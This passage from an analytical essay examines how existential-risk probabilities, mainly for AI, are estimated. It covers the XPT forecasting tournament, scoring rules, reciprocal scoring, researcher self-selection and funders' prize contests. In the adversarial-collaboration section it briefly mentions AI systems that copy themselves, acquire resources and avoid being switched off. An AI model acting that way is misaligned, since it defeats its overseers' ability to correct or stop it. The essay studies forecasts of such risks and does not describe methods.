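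This agreement ends when different estimators compare risks that are closer in size. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear war, 0.074%, was 7.4 times their median for engineered pathogens, 0.01%. Ord ranks the two risks the other way round, with engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe, so the two ratios differ by a factor of nearly 250. Ord's numbers cover existential catastrophe and not just extinction, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the broader category also includes a nuclear war that leaves survivors in permanent ruin.

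Both sources rank AI above nuclear war, so a donor deciding only which of the two to study first could use either source. A donor choosing between nuclear war and engineered pandemics would get opposite advice from them. A donor deciding whether any of these risks justified taking money from malaria would need the sizes of the probabilities as well as their ranking, and those sizes changed by a factor of 750,000.

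## Forecasting tournaments and the limits of track records

The XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risk, put the same questions to superforecasters and to experts who study the dangers. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. Many of the questions were short-range, so the groups' track records could help decide which estimate to believe. Some of those questions have since resolved, but the results give no good reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

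### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that title by accurately forecasting questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

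Neither group was a random sample. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. Three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they had more urgent work. If so, the superforecasters' median was a little too high, the experts' was a little too low, and the real gap between the groups is wider than the tournament found.

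The participants first gave their forecasts privately. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones. The organisers worked on the definitions for about six months, and some ran to three pages. They defined a catastrophe, for example, as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

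For the short-range questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. It also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. Neither reward encourages careful forecasts about 2100, because few people will work hard for a $10 payment 78 years away. So for long-range questions, the institute asked for each person's own estimate with no reward for accuracy, and the medians that people quote from the tournament come from these estimates. It separately rewarded people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

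### What the two groups said

For particular hazards, the experts in this table are the ones who specialise in that hazard.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
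| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about the same | 1 |

The last row shows that the two groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and other natural hazards, where everyone can start from the same records. They disagreed on the hazards that have no such records. This pattern rules out the simplest explanation for the gap, that experts are just gloomier or worse with small numbers.

Estimates varied widely around each group's median. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% was not a shared view either, since a quarter of them said 1% or more and another quarter gave numbers too close to zero to see on the institute's chart. The yearly figures in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential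 Risk Persuasion Tournament* imply that the lowest answer above zero, from either group, was about 1 in 100 billion by 2100 and the highest about 92%. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero, presumably meaning that the risk was extremely low.

### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

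Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change. It passes a standard significance test only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful because the participants spent months talking to each other. News about AI during those months may also have influenced their forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and dropout that high among the experts can shift their median even if nobody changes their forecast.

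Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback. By then, they had forgotten the details. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, found some of them excellent and others closer to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. Sometimes an expert would cite Toby Ord's book to support a forecast, and a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. That objection was reasonable, but it gave the expert no reason to lower the forecast.

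Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the lack of movement in the forecasts is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views than if they updated by Bayes' rule. They think people do this more freely on questions where no result will ever prove them wrong. They support this explanation partly with the forecasts of the people most worried about AI.

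The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a narrower subject and fewer people. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 forecasters and experts, chosen because they disagreed about the danger from AI. According to Karger, the worried group put the risk at about 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and by the end they largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. This makes it hard to blame the original result on rushed comment threads, though a critic could still argue that far more time would have changed their estimates.

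Two groups can reason correctly from the same evidence and still fail to converge. Suppose both accept a piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the worried group should go from 25% to 40%, and the sceptics from 0.1% to 0.2%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40. Most of the evidence on this subject is weak, and weak evidence can't reconcile people who start this far apart.

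The study also looked for short-range events that would change people's minds. If two people disagree about 2100 because they expect different things by 2030, they can settle the disagreement by waiting. Participants forecast these events and said how each would affect their view of the risk. One of the most informative questions was whether an independent testing body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Learning the answer to even the best question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030.

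The two groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics putting the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%. Their estimates for the next 1,000 years were also surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or would at least halve the population and leave people much worse off. Spread evenly over the nine centuries after 2100, the sceptics' 30% comes to about 4% per century. That is some 40 times their estimate for this century, though part of the increase comes from the broader list of outcomes. Karger takes this to mean that the two sides disagree more about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it will.

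He also thinks deeper differences in outlook play a part. In the main tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war as well. They may see the world as fragile, or the hazards may be connected, for instance if better AI makes biological weapons easier to build. The forecasts don't show which explanation is correct.

### The first results

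The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

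The tie conceals opposite mistakes. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
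| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

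These results undercut advice that Narayanan and Kapoor gave in 2024. They distrusted all the tournament's numbers, but wrote that anyone who used them should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. In this tournament the superforecasters did no better overall, and they did worse on AI. But four results about the speed of AI don't show that the experts are right about its danger, because someone can correctly predict that machines will soon win mathematics medals and still be wrong that they will then kill everyone.

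The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any of the long-run risks. The public's forecasts also suggest little connection between the two. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant on forecasts for 2024, which would put them around the 3rd percentile. Yet when they answered in percentages, their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

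Karger had half expected this. In the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said he had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and had found little difference in their short-range forecasts. If both sides expect roughly the same things in the next few years, the events of those years will do little to show which side is right. Even the dates that AI experts and superforecasters gave for advanced AI weren't very far apart, with medians of 2046 and 2060. They disagreed much more about what AI would do to the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

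Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a reason for caution in using track records to judge extinction forecasts, because a rule that always predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero and will still score well as long as people survive to score it.

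More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but that will do little to settle the disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle much either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving until then, and the experts gave it 94%. If humanity survives, someone who began by trusting the two groups equally should favor the superforecasters by about 51 to 49.

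### How many forecasts it would take

A single outcome cannot show whether a small probability was accurate. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an enormous record of such forecasts could not, and they support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one in a million chance gets 1%. G therefore exaggerates rare dangers, sometimes by a factor of thousands, yet in their view the two forecasters' scores would not show that F is better.

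If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, those with probabilities below G's floor, ε = 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor grade the two forecasters by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. F's expected advantage on the events below the floor is proportional to ε. Those events are a fraction ε of the total, so F's average advantage over all events is proportional to ε², which is far smaller than the random variation in the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable", because F and G would each have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of scoring better, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

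The figure of a hundred million assumes that F and G forecast different events, so one can get lucky where the other doesn't. (The figure is rough, and keeping the constant factors would raise it to about two billion.) In a tournament, people can answer the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out that case, so the calculation that follows is not theirs.

On the same questions, F and G get identical scores 99% of the time, and all the luck on those questions cancels. They differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε, and there F's expected lead is

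$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over all the questions, this lead comes to about ε²/4. The variance of the difference between their scores happens to be about ε²/4 as well. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average lead has to be *z* = 1.645 times its standard error, which requires

$$N = \frac{z^2 \times \varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2} = \frac{4z^2}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 108{,}000 \text{ questions.}$$

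That is still far too many questions for any real tournament, but most of them cover events where F and G agree, so they don't help distinguish the two. If the organisers chose only events with true probabilities under 1%, again spread evenly, the average lead and the variance would both rise to about ε/4. The tournament would then need 4*z*²/ε questions, or about 1,000.

Gross exaggeration shows up sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the record counts against the forecaster. The same events could also expose an estimate that was far too low. If the true chance of each was 1%, at least one would probably happen, which would be strong evidence against a forecaster who had said one in a million every time. Smaller probabilities need more events, roughly three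 divided by the probability. Testing forecasts of 0.38% would take about 790 events, and testing forecasts of one in a million about three million.

A track record can reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare events, at least down to about 1 in 1,000, if someone collects the right questions. For extinction, it is hard to decide which questions those are. A list of 300 unlikely bankruptcies, coups and storms would show how well a forecaster judges events of those kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster who is brilliant at calling elections and then announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. This is the stronger half of their argument, and it doesn't depend on the figure of a hundred million. No number of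 other forecasts can make up for the lack of events comparable to the loss of control over AI.

### Whether the log score pushes forecasts up

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring inflates the estimates. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity and can never recover, while one who gives a few per cent to something that never happens loses very little. They argue that, since nobody has a precise estimate of the risk from AI, it is rational for forecasters to report the high end of their range.

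We can test this with a forecaster who thinks that the chance of some event is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The mean of the three is about 3.4%. Here is the log score that the forecaster should expect from three possible reports, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Report | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the median) | −0.234 |
| 3.4% (the mean) | −0.147 |
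| 10% (the high end) | −0.179 |

Reporting the mean gives the best expected score. Under the log score, going down to the median and going up to the high end both lower it, the median by more. The mean is also the best report under the Brier score and every other proper scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that such rules reward the mean, and they suggest that the median might be closer to what we intuitively call the forecaster's true belief.

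The mean can be far above the median, and here it is 34 times as high. The mean is also the right number to bet on, as in the example of the two coins, so the gap isn't a distortion introduced by the scoring. The argument that scoring distorts forecasts works better for a forecaster who cares more about avoiding one ruinous score than about getting a good average, and who might raise every small probability to be safe.

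Fear of an infinite penalty for answering zero can't explain the XPT's headline numbers. Participants gave those estimates with no reward for accuracy, and the handful who answered zero evidently didn't fear such a penalty. If the institute had promised to grade the extinction forecasts in 2100, participants would have had an incentive to answer 0%, because they could receive a score only if humanity survived, and 0% would then be the best possible answer.

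### Rewarding forecasts of other people's forecasts

Nobody can grade an extinction forecast against the outcome, so the tournament's designers looked for another standard. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing accurate forecasters into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The scores are available at once, even for a question about the next century.

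Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this should lead to accurate answers with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If I expect the other team to try hard to be accurate, my best guess at their answer is my best guess at the truth.

People rewarded for giving matching forecasts can also agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. A lazy answer might be zero, a quick internet search might suggest 100 million, and serious modelling might suggest 500 million. All three could win by lazily answering zero. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues suppose that everyone knows at least one of the three always works hard on the question. The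 others must then work hard too if they want to match, provided each believes that everyone who does so will reach the same answer.

A forecaster might also hold back useful information because the other team is unlikely to know it, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

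Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases on 30 June. One group could win prizes for forecasting what actually happened, a second for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did equally well, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which accounted for people's whole range of uncertainty, the group that predicted the superforecasters' answers did slightly worse than the group graded on outcomes. Karger and colleagues then had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters use the method to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The two teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' ranking of the policies still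 looks sensible in hindsight.

The experiment is good evidence that people take as much care when they predict a skilled panel's forecasts as when they predict actual events, but it doesn't show that the panel is right. The superforecasters in the study were good at questions that resolved in less than four weeks, so matching them meant getting close to the truth. Nobody knows whether that is also true for questions about extinction.

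The mathematical model in the paper makes the gap easy to see. Each forecaster receives a signal, which is the truth plus some random noise, and more effort means less noise. The tournament's reward falls as a person's forecast *f* gets further from the average forecast *f̄*. By assumption, the signals are unbiased, so the errors cancel out across the group. Suppose instead that all the forecasters have learned from the same misleading material, and every signal is off by the same amount *b*. The distance that determines each person's reward becomes

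$$(f + b) - (\bar{f} + b) = f - \bar{f},$$

which is exactly what it was before. Everyone earns the same reward, the group's answer is wrong by *b*, and more effort only makes people agree more closely on the wrong number.

For example, if the institute had graded the Olympiad question by reciprocal scoring in 2022, a superforecaster who predicted that the others would say 2.3% would have got a perfect score that autumn. Three years later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard, which made 2.3% nearly as bad as a forecast can be.

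*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written by some of the method's inventors, calls such measures a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard, and says they deserve trust only where they prove useful, for example by predicting things that people can check. That caution applies to one of the tournament's own findings. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who were best at predicting other people's estimates gave lower estimates themselves, for every source of risk. These participants may also be better at judging risk. But the group medians were low, so people with low estimates would have predicted them well just by assuming that others thought roughly as they did. The short-range results so far haven't favoured the optimists, which makes the second explanation at least as likely.

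Narayanan and Kapoor raise two more doubts about reciprocal scoring. The method works only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth, and there may be too little evidence about AI for effort to do that. The XPT partly supports the first doubt, since its participants' estimates still ranged from zero to 92% after months of work. The method also requires that people have no easier way to guess what the others will say. That was roughly true in 2022, but the institute has since published its medians. Anyone who enters a second tournament and wants the prize for matching the superforecasters on extinction by AI can start from 0.38% and adjust it slightly for the news.

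## Whether estimates follow the priorities of those who make them

People who work to prevent existential catastrophe usually give higher probabilities for it than AI researchers or superforecasters do, and hardly anyone disputes this. Critics charge that they would give lower numbers if they had the same evidence but no stake in the answer. A survey of their present opinions can't establish this, because it can't show what they would have believed in a different career.

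### Four explanations for high estimates

People who already think the risk is high are more likely to choose to work on it. This self-selection can raise a field's estimates even if nobody in it has reasoned badly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students put the risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 25%. If one in 100 of the unworried students and one in five of the worried ones enter the field, it gains 9 people who say 1% and 20 who say 25%. The median among those who enter is 25%, although the median among all the students was 1% and nobody has changed their mind.

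Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by what a person would like to be true. Someone who gave up another career to work on existential risk may examine reassuring arguments more harshly than alarming ones. The effect can be hard to see in any single judgement. If a person multiplying six probabilities sets each one a fifth too high, the product roughly triples (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), yet a reviewer who checks the steps one at a time might accept them all.

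People may also defer to respected colleagues and adopt their estimates. Funders can affect the numbers too, by supporting people who agree with them or because people who need grants keep their doubts to themselves. The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Self-selection | Newcomers arrive with high estimates, and joining the field doesn't raise them |
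| Motivated reasoning | Estimates rise after people commit a career or money, and errors tend to make their work look more important |
| Deference | Estimates cluster around those of prominent members and move when theirs do |
| Funders' influence | People who depend on a funder give estimates closer to the funder's, especially under their own names |

### A summit and a lecture audience

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed the people due to attend. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023, though the researchers were asked only about AI. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment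 meant. One put extinction below 10% and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The organisers warned that the respondents were self-selected. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by central members of the same circle, and then polled them. The critic's main example was that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to the danger of people using AI to seize power, a priority that several widely read memos had promoted. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

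If deference were strong, the estimates should cluster, and they do when compared as ratios but not in percentage points. Their standard deviation is 24 percentage points, about the same as among the AI researchers. But the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, a factor of 3.6, while the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by AI in the XPT spanned a factor of 48. Self-selection would produce the same pattern, because a meeting that attracts nobody below 5% leaves out the very small estimates that make ratios large.

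The audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave even higher estimates. They had come to Harvard in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written. Soares had given the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, 77%. He also co-wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

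Before the talk, their mean probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. But they were also unusually concerned about AI risk. Ninety-three percent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

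The estimates people gave before the talk were not significantly related to how much they had read about the subject. That fits self-selection, since the talk's title would have attracted worried people whether or not they knew the arguments. Exposure could still have an effect, because people who had read a great deal and found it unconvincing might have stayed at home.

After a 13-minute talk, 35 minutes of conversation and some audience questions, the mean rose to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers moved most:

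| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The row for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that expertise makes people less worried. The newcomers' shift is clearer. An hour with an advocate can greatly raise an estimate, and years among people who share the advocate's view might do the same.

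The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs with greater clarity. But newcomers who deferred to a confident speaker would have answered the same way. Some may also have felt social pressure, which the anonymous format would reduce but not remove. Both surveys took place on the same evening, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

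### Long-range forecasts and confirming evidence

Karger and colleagues have more direct evidence for motivated reasoning. In the XPT, the people most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also expected other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were.

Karger and colleagues attribute both findings to the tendency to seek confirming evidence, which they also blame for the tournament's failure to produce agreement. People forecasting next year have a reason to consider both sides, because they could be embarrassed if they are wrong, but few of the participants will be alive in 2100 to see how their forecasts turned out. Someone who mostly looks for agreement is also likely to overestimate how common it is.

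Each finding also has an innocent explanation. Many worried people expect the danger to come from machines far more capable than today's, so their forecasts should look unusual only at long range.

The errors about other people's forecasts could come from a tendency on both sides to assume that others' views are close to their own. Suppose the typical forecast is 2%, and everyone guesses it to be halfway between their own forecast and the true figure. A person at 30% guesses 16% and misses by 14 percentage points. A person at 0.1% guesses about 1% and misses by about one point. Both have projected their own opinions to the same degree, but only the more worried person's error is easy to see.

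Sceptics could also look for evidence that confirms their beliefs. The six superforecasters who answered exactly zero also made an extreme forecast for which nobody will be able to hold them accountable. The findings are good evidence that strong beliefs have more influence where feedback is absent, but weaker evidence that this happens more to people who are worried about existential risk.

### Shared values and a close community

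Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that personal values enter the estimates before anyone calculates them. They call the field's dominant school a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that people will become something better than human, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the view that the far future matters most. They point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

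Two people can agree on every fact and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe if they disagree about which outcomes count as one. If both expect a 10% chance of permanent but comfortable stagnation, the one who counts it as a catastrophe will give a total ten percentage points higher. This argument doesn't apply to estimates that cover only extinction. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of extinction from the question of which futures are worth having.

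Cremer and Kemp also think that researchers favour speculative dangers. The large amount of data on climate change limits what anyone can plausibly claim about it. Nobody has built the AI systems that people fear, so it is easier to tell a complete story in which they kill everyone and harder to rule that story out. Cremer and Kemp conclude that such judgements inevitably reflect researchers' preferences, biases and imagination to some degree, and that quantifying them makes them look objective. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it is a number, even if no grounded method produced it, because most probabilities do come from such a method.

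Cremer and Kemp don't measure how much these biases change any estimate, and the direction of the effect isn't obvious. A person who longs for a technological utopia has a motive to believe that AI will go well, but wanting to do important work is a reason to believe that the risk is high. Without knowing which motive is stronger, one can't infer from these values that the estimates are too high.

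The field is also small, and its members have similar backgrounds. Cremer and Kemp note that most of it is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. They propose including a wider range of people, partly because models of group problem-solving suggest that a diverse group can be more accurate than a group of individually better judges. This would help if the newcomers made different mistakes, but it would do little to correct mistakes that everyone makes for lack of evidence.

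*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how deference could work in practice. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, chooses a career on their advice and ends up building language models at a technology company. According to the paper, the people around this student form a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, so the student meets many of the same people and assumptions at every stage.

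Much of this is true of any science. Physicists also recruit students, read the same journals and give each other prizes. But experiments can show that a belief physicists share is wrong, and no experiment can do this for an estimate of a 25% chance of extinction by 2100.

Outside review could partly make up for this. David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest probability among Carlsmith's reviewers, writes a series about how effective altruists form their beliefs. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many people who work on existential risk belong to it. In *Epistemics Part 1*, he observes that effective altruists often publish in blogs, forums, podcasts and reports commissioned by foundations, without the anonymous review by independent experts that scholarly work gets. He acknowledges that his own blog is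 largely unvetted too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise says that by building their own institutions, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Carlsmith's report is a partial exception, since the foundation that employed him also published reviews by people who disagreed with him. Readers could see more disagreement than they would with most journal articles, but the foundation chose which reviewers to invite.

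A researcher inside effective altruism has used a story about a consultant to argue that motivated reasoning can affect estimates. In the 1990s the consultant analysed the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for a start-up that paid generously and applied no pressure. On rereading the analysis about ten years later, the consultant found that almost every choice had slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers had missed the problem because each choice was reasonable.

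The researcher argued that effective altruists face the same danger because they have moral reasons to prefer certain answers, seldom find out whether they were right, and have little contact with outsiders whose disagreement they take seriously. If motivated reasoning is common among them, outside checks should mostly find errors in favour of the organisation being checked. Some checks have found such errors. An analyst followed up people whose careers the advice organisation 80,000 Hours believed it had changed, and some described a much smaller effect than it had claimed. An outside review of a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster also estimated a lower cost-effectiveness than the charity's own analysis.

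These examples concern the value of organisations' work, not the probability of extinction. The pattern may also arise because people tend to re-examine the most impressive claims. Those claims are the most likely to have been inflated by chance errors, so they usually shrink under scrutiny even when everyone has been honest. The researcher later judged that the evidence was strong for some motivated reasoning in the movement, but insufficient to show how common it was.

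### Funders and the prizes for disagreement

A few donors funded much of the early field. Cremer and Kemp count $196 million in grants from Open Philanthropy alone for potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it was for existential risk. A donor this large can raise the average published estimate by funding people who already think the risk is high, even if no one changes their estimate.

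In a forum post introducing *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper. Some of these disputes were about whether it should be published, and whether funders would then refuse to support them and their institutions. Defenders of the movement reply that it is unusually open to criticism and that few other critics have suffered serious consequences. Other critics answer that people who fear such consequences don't publish, so few examples would be expected even if the fear were justified. If so, counting published critiques can't show whether the movement is open to criticism.

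In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to deal with the problem by paying people to change its mind. It published its own probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that could replace human workers in any job at low cost, and offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to change one of them by enough.

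| Claim | Probability | Thresholds for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of AGI and suffers an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

Anyone who moved the probability of catastrophe below 3% or above 75% would have earned $1.5 million. Each threshold is a factor of five from 15%, but the rules were easier for sceptics to meet than for pessimists, because the higher threshold requires stronger evidence. By Bayes' rule, falling to 3% takes evidence about six times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, while rising to 75% takes evidence 17 times as likely if one is coming as if none is.

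The Fund still judged the entries itself. The probabilities were those of one member of its team, Nick Beckstead, who found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable and his total perhaps somewhat low. The Fund acknowledged in its announcement that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit a mistake. It therefore arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters, who could award $200,000 or more to an entry that deserved one of the largest prizes but hadn't received it. A critic who thought no number was justified would have had trouble winning the main prizes, which required moving a probability from one number to another, but could have tried for a separate $200,000 prize for the best critique.

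FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended, the Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The most direct test of whether a funder would give up its own estimate therefore produced no result.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and received 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winners, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. None of the six titles suggests an argument for higher risk. The foundation gave a larger prize, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute for the XPT, calling its results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's research after the XPT.

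A funder that wanted only high estimates would not have given prize money to critics. But a funder can reward critics without agreeing with them. The judges didn't endorse every conclusion they rewarded, and the announcement gave no revised probabilities.

*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 in what had been a one-donor field. It also finds that research attention and grants were poorly matched. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. This counts against the idea that researchers simply follow grants, although companies employ interpretability researchers whose salaries don't appear as grants.

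### Interests on the other side

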